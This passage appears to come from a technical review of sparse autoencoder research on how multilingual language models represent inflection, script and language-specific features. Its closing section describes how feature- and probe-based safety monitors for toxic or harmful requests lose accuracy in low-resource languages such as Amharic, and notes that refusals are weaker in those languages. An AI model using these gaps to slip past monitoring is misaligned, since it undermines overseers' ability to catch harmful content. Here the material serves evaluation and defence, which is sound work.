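Excluding the outliers Irish and Welsh, the densest languages still used about 2.4 times as many features per token as Gujarati. The listed languages give little support to the idea that density increases with inflection, though Cohere Labs did not test this. A word with more grammatical values needs more features in a dictionary that represents each value separately, but Yoruba, which has very little inflection, has about the same density as Polish, which has a great deal. Marathi nouns and verbs have more forms than English ones, yet Marathi text activates fewer features per token.

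Tokenisation does not explain the pattern either. Languages whose text the tokeniser splits into smaller pieces had, if anything, slightly lower densities (a rank correlation of −0.16). The choice of unit still matters, since Gujarati moves from last place to the middle when density is measured per character, while Irish remains high. For studying inflection, a count per word would be most useful, because a long Turkish word may activate different features on each of its tokens.

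Script seems to matter more, since South Asian languages written in Indic scripts have the lowest densities. But these languages also share vocabulary, grammar and a region, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of script. The study did not test another possible cause, the amount of text in each language in the model's original training data. Density would not simply follow the amount of text, because Polish and Maltese have nearly the same density even though much more text is available in Polish.

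The variation also matters for choosing L0. These SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can differ between languages. A TopK dictionary would give Irish and Gujarati the same number of active features per token, which adds to the earlier concern about choosing L0 on English text.

The classification of features gives stronger evidence about word forms. A feature that fired only on *evlerimde* would count as specific to Turkish. The global version has only 226 language-specific features. Just over half belong to Irish or Welsh, which leaves about 108 for the other 59 languages, and 40 of the 61 languages have at most one. Some form-specific features could be in the mixed group if the same string of letters also occurs in other languages, and features for very rare forms may not have fired on the test sentences. Even so, this dictionary shows little sign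 of having separate features for inflected words.

The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, if it applies here, predicts much the same. A feature would need to fire on about one in 16,000 tokens to be learned. With 61 languages sharing the text equally, a form that occurs in only one language would have to make up about one in 270 of that language's tokens. In English, only a few dozen words are that common, nearly all of them function words such as *the* and *of*. Form-specific features may therefore be scarce because the dictionary has little width for each language, and a much wider dictionary trained on Turkish alone could contain many of them.

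Grammatical endings are more likely than individual word forms to be common enough to get their own features, because many words share them. One of the few feature descriptions that the team checked by hand is for the endings of conjugated Nepali verbs. This suggests that even a dictionary with little room for individual word forms can have a feature for an inflectional pattern in a single language.

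## Do languages share grammatical features or have their own?

A feature for a value such as plural has even more occurrences to cover if several languages share it. If a feature fires on English *houses*, French *maisons*, Turkish *evler* and other plural nouns, it represents inflection separately from the words that carry it. If each language has its own plural feature, the dictionary needs more entries, but each entry can still cover many nouns. Research on multilingual models has found both kinds of feature, though most of these studies used methods that would overlook features for single word forms.

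### Grammatical features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. The study covers those 23 languages, including Chinese, Vietnamese, Russian, Arabic and Turkish. The researchers trained an SAE with about 33,000 features on the middle layer of each model, using 250 million tokens from The Pile, a mostly English collection of text.

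They trained a linear probe on treebank sentences for each language and each kind of grammatical value labelled in at least six languages. Each probe takes one vector per sentence, so they summed the activations over all the sentence's tokens.

They then measured how much each SAE feature influenced each probe, using a method called attribution patching. It multiplies the change in a feature's strength between two inputs by the slope of the probe's score *m*:

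$$\text{effect of feature } i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i^{\text{old}}\big)$$

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that estimates of this kind did not reliably predict how a model's output would change. The estimates should be exact here because the probe computes a weighted sum of activations in the same layer that the SAE reconstructs, so the slope is constant.

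For each language and grammatical value, Brinkmann and colleagues listed the 32 most influential features. They compared the lists *A* and *B* of different languages by

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap reached 50%, which for two languages means sharing about 21 of the 32 features. Two random lists from a dictionary of this size would almost never share a feature. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender, and others fired on plural nouns or past-tense verbs in several languages. Overlap was higher for values that many languages mark, such as number, and was mostly similar in the two models.

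The number of languages in which a feature was influential roughly followed a power law. For most values, several features were influential in nearly all languages, while many more were influential in only a few.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested which features the probes depended on by setting to zero every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64% (67% in the first version of the paper). The probes therefore rely mostly on a small group of shared features.

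They conclude that the models rely on shared representations, but this experiment cannot establish that. The probe reads the layer in which the features were removed, so its accuracy depends only on that layer's activations and not on how the model uses them afterwards.

### What the lists of 32 features leave out

Adding up a sentence's activations makes form-specific features hard to find. Suppose again that *houses* is **h** + **p**. The general "plural" feature contributes 1 along **p** whenever it fires on a plural noun. A feature for *houses* fires at √2 in a direction that is only partly **p**, so it also contributes 1 along **p**, but only when *houses* appears. If *houses* accounts for one in 1,000 plural nouns, its feature's average contribution is a thousandth of what a feature that fired on every plural noun would contribute, and it would have little chance of being among the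 top 32.

If a dictionary had only form-specific features, the lists would consist of features for each language's most common plurals, and we would expect little overlap. The observed overlap is evidence against such a dictionary, but the real one could still contain hundreds of form-specific features further down the ranking. A shared feature can also be narrow. The earlier example of a feature that fires on *love*, *Liebe* and *amor* suggests that another could fire on French *gens* and Turkish *insanlar*, both meaning "people", but on no other plurals. It would count as shared without representing plural in general.

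A sum also grows with sentence length, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain a plural, a past tense or almost any other value. Features that fire on most tokens could therefore help many probes in many languages without representing grammar. If this explained most of the overlap between languages, unrelated grammatical values should also have similar lists of features. But the sets of multilingual features for two different values overlapped by only 13.9% on average, so sentence length is probably a minor factor.

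Singular and masculine were an exception, sharing 40.6% of their features. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages mark the two together, as French does in *il* ("he"). Some of the shared features may therefore represent "masculine singular", like the features for bundles of endings in the earlier calculation. But sentences with a masculine word usually also contain a singular word, often the same one, so the probes may have learned to treat evidence of one as evidence of the other. Examining the features word by word would show which explanation is right.

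The fixed length of the lists also affects the overlap. Suppose three features carry nearly all the information about grammatical number and are the same in two languages. The other 29 places on each list then go to features that hardly matter. If those 29 all differ, the overlap is 3/61, or about 5%, although the two languages represent number in almost the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues found that a few features had most of the effect and many others had small effects. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that languages represent a value separately, and an overlap of 50% does not mean that half of the representation is shared.

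Near-duplicate features can also inflate the count. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of number features in Pythia-70m that behaved almost identically, and suspect that their SAEs had split single features in two. Both halves of a pair could appear on every language's list, and one shared feature would then count as two.

### A dictionary trained mostly on English

The SAEs' training text favours shared features. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, if 0.1% of the training text were Turkish, a Turkish word form would have to make up about one in 33 Turkish tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature, and hardly any word is that common. The dictionary therefore has almost no opportunity to learn features for Turkish forms, and a plural feature learned mainly from English may be the best available match for *evler*. The fact that this feature fires on *evler* still shows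 that the model represents plural in similar directions in both languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested how well the Llama dictionary works in other languages by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. A score of 1 means the predictions are no worse, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero.

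| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

Turkish and Finnish score below English, as we would expect if the dictionary lacked features for their inflection, but Chinese scores lowest and has almost no inflection. The amount of training text in each language may explain the differences, though Indonesian scores well and is not a major language on the web. Even for Turkish, the dictionary preserves most of the information the model needs for its predictions.

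### Changing the grammar of a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the shared features affect what the models write. They had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to a multiple of its highest observed strength. They chose one shared feature by hand for each grammatical contrast: singular or plural, present or past, and masculine or feminine (except in Turkish, which has no gender). They then ran their probes on the translations to see whether the grammatical value had changed. The test sentences were simple, such as *Hasan arıyor* ("Hasan is calling") and *Hasan aradı* ("Hasan called").

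One feature was often enough to change a translation's number, tense or gender, though for some values it usually was not. The probes for other values usually gave the same answer as before, so the change was fairly specific. This is better evidence than the ablation because the model had to produce a different text. The test also covers Turkish endings, but only for number and tense, which English marks too. The study has no comparable test for Turkish case or possessor.

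The researchers also tried more natural sentences and found that the best strength differed between languages and grammatical values. Some attempts failed or produced nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the output, so recognising a plural and writing one may depend partly on different features. A model could then use a shared feature to read *evler* and separate features to produce Turkish plurals.

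### Plural verbs in Romance languages

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature for producing plurals that languages may share. They trained an SAE on Pythia-70m's output table and identified the feature that most strongly promoted plural verbs in their English test sentences. They then listed the 100 tokens whose vectors pointed most strongly in that feature's direction. Besides English verbs such as *are* and *have*, the list includes Portuguese *são* and French *sont* ("are") and Italian *hanno* ("have"). They conclude that the features for choosing verb forms are not limited to one language.

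This is only a hint, because all their prompts were in English and they did not check whether the feature makes the model write *sont* in a French sentence. The three verbs are also translations of *are* and *have*, the English verbs that the feature promotes most. Their vectors could therefore be similar mainly because of this shared meaning, and only slightly because the verbs are plural. Regular plurals such as French *parlent* ("they speak") would be a better test, but many such verbs probably have no token of their own in Pythia's vocabulary. The corresponding list for singular verbs contains only English words and word pieces, with no *est* or *ha*.

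An incidental result from the same study is more relevant to inflection within a language. Pythia appeared to predict the last token of a split verb, such as *up* + *holds*, with the same features it uses for single-token singular verbs. If so, these features apply to the singular ending however the tokeniser splits the word. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not examine this systematically.

### Neurons for agreement

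Studies of individual neurons suggest less sharing. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one with an error. For each type of error, they searched the residual stream in all layers for the 1% of neurons whose activity differed most reliably between the two versions. In Gemma-3-4B, setting these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on English grammar by an average of 21 points, so the neurons affect its judgements.

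The table shows results for agreement in Russian noun phrases, where an adjective must match its noun in gender, number and case. Two random sets of neurons would overlap by 1%.

| Compared with Russian noun-phrase agreement | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Other tests of noun-phrase agreement in Russian | 39% |
| Other kinds of agreement in Russian | 26% |
| Russian grammar without agreement | 19% |
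| English agreement | 11% |
| English grammar without agreement | 6% |

Agreement neurons overlap across languages more than chance predicts, but those for Russian overlap more with neurons for unrelated Russian grammar than with those for English agreement. English and Chinese agreement neurons overlapped by only 2% on average, though Chinese is a poor comparison because most of its tests concern which classifier word goes with a noun, or the gender of pronouns.

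Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared subject–verb agreement in number across 57 languages. Languages with more similar syntax shared more agreement neurons (a rank correlation of 0.46). In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton. Related languages also tend to have similar words and endings, so the correlation might not be due to syntax alone.

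Within Russian, pairs of word inflection tests shared 44% of their neurons on average, compared with 21% when a word inflection test was paired with a test from another category. This suggests some general machinery for detecting wrong forms. In English, tests of irregular forms had only 4% of their neurons in common. Models may therefore handle irregular forms more individually, but few tests fall into this category.

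These results are compatible with those of Brinkmann and colleagues. The neurons respond to errors, whereas the probes detect a grammatical value in correct text. The neuron study also includes early and late layers, while the SAEs cover only the middle layer. A feature's direction usually combines many neurons, so languages could share a plural direction even if different neurons stand out most in each language.

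### Features for one language

Other researchers searched for features that respond to a single language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through each model and scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average strength in the other nine. In most languages one feature clearly stood out, and in some a second did too.

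These features respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues took Spanish sentences that end in a noun and replaced the noun with its French or Korean equivalent. The Spanish feature was more active on the foreign noun than when that noun appeared alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. Both effects were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. A feature tied to particular Spanish word forms would not become more active on a foreign noun because of the Spanish words before it.

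To test whether the model uses these features, they removed each feature's direction from the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{d}} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Here **d̂** is the feature's direction with length 1. Removing this direction takes out more than setting the feature to zero would, since other features may point partly in the same direction. Removing a language's top two features made the model's predictions much worse in that language but affected other languages much less. In some layers, removing both French features worsened predictions in French by more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

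*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* covers 15 languages, including Turkish, Russian and Korean. Its method, SAE-LAPE, keeps features that fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its sample texts. Such a feature counts as specific to a language if it fires less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features across all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

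Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Artificially activating them could make the model write in that language. The features also identified the language of a text about as well as a standard language-identification tool.

Both methods select features that are active throughout a language's text, so they are unlikely to find features specific to one word form. No single word form makes up 10% of Turkish text, so such a feature would fall below the threshold one method uses. The ranking by Deng and colleagues has no such threshold, but a feature for *evlerimde* would still have an average strength near zero. The 540 features therefore do not include everything specific to one language, and the remaining features are not necessarily shared.

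Language-specific features don't show that a model keeps each language's grammar separate. A model could represent the Turkish word *evler* ("houses") as "house" plus "plural" plus "Turkish", with only the last part specific to the language. Removing "Turkish" would then damage the model's Turkish even if the model used the same plural feature for Turkish and English.

### Training on different mixtures of languages

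Training either a model or its dictionary heavily on English could make features look more widely shared than they otherwise would. Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English between 20% and 90% of the text, and trained one more model without any English. They trained the dictionaries for these models on equal amounts of text in each language, so the dictionaries' training was not English-heavy.

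For each feature, they recorded the share *p*<sub>*l*</sub> of its active text sequences that came from language *l*, and computed

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

*H* is zero if the feature fires in only one language and highest if it fires equally in all languages. Average *H* was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern appeared with every mixture, and the average peaked in layers 5 and 6 in the model without English. Shared features therefore do not require a dominant language or any English. About 76% of features in the Tiny Aya dictionary were universal, which is further evidence that English-heavy SAE training text is not the only reason for sharing.

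The averages give more weight to features that fire more often, so rare features hardly affect them. A middle layer could therefore have a high score and still contain thousands of features that each represent a single Arabic or German form.

In the examples that the researchers traced by hand, the features involved in choosing determiners, such as *the*, were mostly specific to one language. German and French determiners change with gender and number, and German ones also with case, so this result is relevant to inflection. But it may also reflect differences in how languages use determiners. Chinese, for example, lacks determiners in the European sense.

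In one Arabic example, features in the first layer linked *qalb* ("heart") to an older sense of "change". Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the word's history. But words for both meanings use the root *q-l-b*, so the features may be responding to its consonants. A root feature would be broader than a lexeme feature, and a test that compared only the forms of *qalb* would not distinguish the two.

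### Can shared and form-specific features coexist?

Even when a dictionary has shared grammatical features, features for specific word forms can make the code sparser, but the shared features fire more often. In training text that mixes languages, a "plural" feature can fire in every language that marks number, while the form *evlerimde* occurs only in Turkish. Adding languages should therefore favour shared features if the dictionary's width is fixed.

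But the need to represent the language itself has the opposite effect. If all the text is Turkish, the direction for "Turkish" is always present, and the SAE can include it in the constant part of its reconstruction without adding to the L1 penalty. If the text is in several languages, the SAE needs an active feature to represent "Turkish". *Evlerimde* then has five directions instead of four, and a single feature for the whole form lowers the L1 penalty by 5 − √5, or 2.76, instead of 2. Whether this outweighs the greater rarity of each form depends on the mixture of languages and the width of the dictionary.

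A dictionary can also use fewer active features by merging "plural" and "Turkish" into a "Turkish plural" feature, which takes fewer entries than giving each word form its own feature. For 23 languages that share the same ten grammatical values, separate features for languages and values take 33 entries, while one feature per combination takes 230. The difference is under 1% of a dictionary as wide as the one Brinkmann and colleagues used. Sparsity could therefore produce language-specific grammatical features long before it produced features for most word forms. Finding a "Turkish plural" feature would not prove that the model represents plural differently in Turkish, because the dictionary could have merged two directions that the model keeps separate.

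Absorption can also divide words between a shared feature and a form-specific one, as when the "plural" feature does not fire on *children*. In a dictionary trained mostly on English, these gaps would mainly affect common English plurals, because Turkish plurals are too rare to get their own features. The shared feature might then cover Turkish plurals more completely than English ones. A dictionary trained on Turkish could have the opposite pattern, with gaps at *evler* and other common Turkish plurals. A plural feature that works well on Turkish in an English-trained dictionary is therefore weak evidence about how a Turkish-trained dictionary would treat the same words.

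The balance between shared and language-specific features probably also varies by layer. Brinkmann and colleagues' SAEs cover only the middle layer, where Harrasse and colleagues' results suggest that sharing is greatest. Early layers have to recognise the spellings *houses* and *evler*, and late layers have to produce them, so form-specific features are more likely there than in the middle layer, which provides the best evidence for shared grammar.

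## Do findings made on English hold for other languages?

A "plural" feature that researchers find in English text may also fire on Turkish *evler* ("houses"), but for most features nobody has checked. English can shape a result through the model's training text, the SAE's training text, or the examples used to label the feature.

A model that has read little Turkish may represent Turkish case poorly, and then no dictionary can contain a good feature for it. Even if the model represents case well, an SAE trained on English web pages has had little chance to learn a feature for it. If a feature's label is based only on English texts, it gives no information about what the feature does in Turkish.

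When no feature fires on Turkish datives, a probe can again show whether the dictionary missed the dative or the model doesn't represent it. If a feature fires on the right words but has a misleading label, only the label needs to change.

Some findings do not carry over even between models trained on identical text. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared small English models that differed in size and random starting point. Attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at nearly the same stage of training in all of them, but their positions in the network varied more. Trott also cites work that found similar circuits in models trained on different languages. A finding about what a model computes may therefore extend to a Turkish model even if a finding about where in the network it does so does not.

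### How much of the evidence is English?

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in language models, published up to July 2025. Of these, 91% tested English and 69% tested only English. Most of the 140 articles on internal mechanisms also covered only English. One English model, BERT, accounts for 30% of all the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

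The review also collected 1,557 accuracy scores covering 113 languages. It sorted the languages into five levels by how much text and software exists for them, and accuracy rose by about 7 points with each level. But the analysis does not control for morphological richness, so if richly inflected languages tend to have fewer of these resources, any effect of inflection would appear as an effect of resources.

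There is less evidence for SAEs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies up to October 2026 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and only eight had linguistic structure as their main topic. They conclude that the existing work, which includes Italian and several multilingual sets, does not justify extending results to all low-resource languages or to "morphologically diverse systems", because tokenisation, script, word frequency and syntax can each change the dictionary that an SAE learns. They also warn that one SAE design can look better than another only because its training text covered the relevant concepts better.

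### One language in two alphabets

Researchers can change the script of a Serbian text without changing its grammar, because Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet and a program can convert one into the other letter by letter. *Kuća* ("house") and its plural *kuće* become *кућа* and *куће*, and the inflection and word order stay the same. If a feature activates differently on the two versions, inflection cannot be the reason.

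Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test features of Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for comparison. For every layer, Karne recorded which of a dictionary's 16,384 features fired on the last token of each text. The overlap between two texts is again the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either.

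| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

In one middle layer, about 22 features fired on each text. For two texts with that many features each, an overlap of 0.73 means they share about 19, 0.39 about 12, and 0.13 about 5. Many features therefore respond to a sentence's meaning across languages, especially in the lower-middle layers, where the overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase peaked at 0.57.

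Karne then tested the labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models describe features based on the texts that activate them most. The test used features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "Olympic athletes". It counted a miss when such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
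|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the label still fits about 93% of the time on reworded English, 74% on Serbian in Latin script and 65% on Serbian in Cyrillic. The "Olympic athletes" feature fired on all four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the Cyrillic Serbian one. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the Latin-script Serbian one.

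The paper's headline figure, that features miss Serbian up to four times as often as English, overstates the difference between languages. Karne chose features that already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. This favors other English and Russian versions of those sentences, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, and its ratio of misses rose from 1.02 in layer 16 to 1.35 in layer 53.

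The misses come from the features themselves, which respond less reliably to Serbian, though their labels don't indicate this. The labelling examples were not the cause, since the rates hardly changed when Karne dropped the requirement that labels describe content, and labels from two different language models gave similar results.

The experiment included no probe, so it is unclear whether the model or the dictionary is responsible for the misses. Karne suggests that the amount of text in each language explains them. English makes up 40% to 45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian under 0.3%, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. These figures fit the order of the misses, but scarce text could weaken the model's representations, the dictionary's features or both. A miss also doesn't necessarily mean that the information is absent, since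 another feature may carry it, as in absorption.

Tokenisation may also contribute. The same Serbian text takes 2.26 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin. Karne found that sentences with a larger difference in token count had only slightly lower overlap between scripts (r = −0.17). But that check used overlap averaged over all layers, not the misses in layer 53, where the scripts differ most.

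The study reveals little about individual word forms because it uses the last token of each sentence, presumably the full stop in most cases, to represent the whole sentence. It is useful as a control for questions about inflection. It found a gap of nine percentage points between texts with identical grammar, so a gap of that size between English and Turkish would not need a morphological explanation.

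### Does script matter more than structure?

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about script. They studied neurons and SAE features that fire mainly on one language, in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They converted text in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters and searched again for such neurons and features. The new set for each language usually had an overlap below 0.3 with the original set and almost none with the English set. For Hindi, even removing the diacritics from the converted text changed most of the units in the set.

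The contrast with Serbian arises mainly because the two studies counted different features. Karne counted every active feature, whereas Verma and colleagues counted only those tied to one language. Script is a strong clue to a text's language, so their selection favours features that respond to script. A "house" feature that fires on English and on Hindi in both scripts would be in Karne's count but not in theirs. Hindi converted to Latin script by software is also unusual text, while Serbian speakers write both of their scripts every day. The larger models could translate the converted text fairly well, so a failure to understand it does not fully explain the low overlap.

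Verma and colleagues tested whether the language-specific units depend on sentence structure by shuffling the words in each sentence. Most of the units stayed the same, with overlaps often above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Korean. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the neurons that stayed language-specific after shuffling to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Hindi to 2.79 times its normal level, compared with 1.06 times for the same number of random neurons.

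However, "structure" here means word order, and shuffling the words of a Russian sentence leaves every ending in place. A unit that responds to the dative ending *-am* would still respond after shuffling but might stop when the text changes to Latin letters, so it would look like a script unit even though it responds to case. The experiment therefore can't show that script matters more than inflection.

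The same difficulty affects any comparison between languages, because several things usually change together:

| Comparison | Script | Amount of training text | Tokens per word | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic | differs | probably differs | differs | same |
| Hindi and Hindi in Latin letters | differs | differs | probably differs | same |
| Russian and Serbian in Cyrillic | nearly the same | differs | differs | similar |
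| English and Turkish | nearly the same | differs | differs | differs |

Only the comparison of English with Turkish involves a large difference in inflection, but the amount of text and the number of tokens also differ. If a Turkish feature missed more words than its English counterpart, any of these three differences could be the cause.

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* confirmed that models predict agglutinative languages such as Turkish less well than languages it classes as fusional, including English. The gap shrank most when the training sets were equal in size, after correcting for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. The study found some evidence that tokenisation quality contributes to the gap, but none that the match between tokens and morphemes does. It concludes that no language is harder for a model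 because of its morphology. Although the study tested prediction and not learned dictionaries, its result makes the amount of training text the first explanation to rule out when dictionaries differ between languages.

### Do models work in English internally?

Features found on English would apply to other languages almost automatically if models converted every text into English before processing it. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models do something close to this. They used the logit lens, which compares a middle-layer activation with the model's output table and reads off the best-matching token. When Llama-3.1-70B was writing the French words for "water", "lake" and "sun", the middle layers gave the English words first. Small grammatical words such as *le* and *du* did not show this pattern.

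They repeated the test on 720 generated sentences per model, counting words whose English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has the most multilingual training. In a second experiment, they added a vector to the activations to make the model write about a chosen topic. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the output language.

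The logit lens always returns a token, and the tokens these models have learned best are mostly English words. It could therefore return the English word "water" for an activation that represents water in no particular language. The steering result avoids this problem, but it could also mean that models represent topics more clearly in English text.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the choice of language from the content. They picked sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi into English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the activation on the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a different sentence translated in the successful direction. If that works equally well, the activation cannot be supplying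 the content.

| Layer from which copying has the effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16 of Gemma, copying in an activation from the wrong sentence switched the output to English just as well as copying one from the right sentence, but at layer 17 the two had different effects. On a four-choice reading test, copying the right activation raised accuracy from 22% to 71%, while copying the wrong one left it near chance. Qian and Scherrer conclude that an English default comes first, then the content, and the final choice of language much later.

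Both studies found that English has a special position, but Schut and colleagues looked at which words the middle layers resemble, while Qian and Scherrer looked at when a copied activation changes the output. An English default that is independent of the sentence does not show that the content itself is in English. The copied activation also came from a prompt that ended by naming the target language, so the early switch may show only that English is easy to select. The model in the last section that was trained without any English still had shared features in its middle layers, which also suggests that the content need not be in English.

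The result on small grammatical words is probably the most relevant part of this debate for inflection. Turkish uses endings for much of what English expresses in separate words, as in *evlerimde* ("in my houses"). A model could pass "house" through something like English and still need another way to represent the possessor and the case. Schut and colleagues tested French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, none of which builds words the way Turkish does.

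Qian and Scherrer also found that SAEs captured the English default poorly. In layers 15 and 16 of Gemma, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that switched the output to English, compared with 76% to 80% in layers 13 and 17. Adding or removing selected features did not change the output language, although copying whole activations switched 76% to 97% of outputs. A researcher who looked for English bias only among a dictionary's features could therefore underestimate it. These results come mainly from Gemma, because the dictionaries for the other two models reconstructed the last token poorly.

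### What could a monitor miss?

Developers might use features to watch for dangerous or abusive content, which makes gaps between languages a practical problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tested such a monitor for toxic text with dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It scored each feature *f* by how much more often it fires somewhere in a toxic text than in a clean one:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

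The monitor flags a text if any of up to ten top-scoring features fires on any token. Features chosen on English gave an F1 above 0.90 in English. The same features worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. The larger model did better across languages.

This order does not follow morphological richness, since Russian inflects heavily and Chinese hardly at all, yet the English features worked better on Russian. A shortage of training text is also unlikely to explain the Chinese result, because the model comes from a Chinese company. The paper gives the scores for individual languages only in a plot. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67. F1 also does not distinguish missed toxic texts from false alarms, and a language whose words split into many tokens gives each feature more chances to fire by mistake.

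*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features to detect toxic text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. Classifiers trained on the target language did best, and those trained on English did moderately worse. A developer with labelled examples in the target language should therefore train on them, though this does not help if the dictionary lacks a suitable feature.

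A test with more difficult examples found much larger losses. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a linear probe on English activations to recognise harmful requests and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions. In the hard version, they resembled harmful ones, as a question about how to kill a computer process does. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

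| Language | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B showed a similar pattern. Balani and Panda were responding to Aziz and colleagues (2026), who found that a probe of this kind works almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though models refuse harmful requests far less often in those languages. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the model detects the harm but applies the wrong threshold. But they used easy harmless examples, and Balani and Panda also got high scores with easy examples.

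Morphology does not fully explain why the probe's score fell more in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic than in Mandarin and Vietnamese. The first three are richly inflected, but so is Arabic, where the score fell by about as much as in Mandarin. The number of tokens does not explain everything either, since Qwen's tokeniser splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, yet the score fell far less in Hindi. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenisation from that of how much text a language has.

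The requests were machine-translated, which further complicates the results. Balani and Panda translated them back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but the probe worked much better on some of them than on others. However, the check counts matching characters, so one mistranslated word would barely change the score, and in the hard version one such word can make a harmful request harmless. The monitor was also a probe, not an SAE feature. Probes did better than features, at least on first letters, so a monitor that used one feature would probably not do better here.

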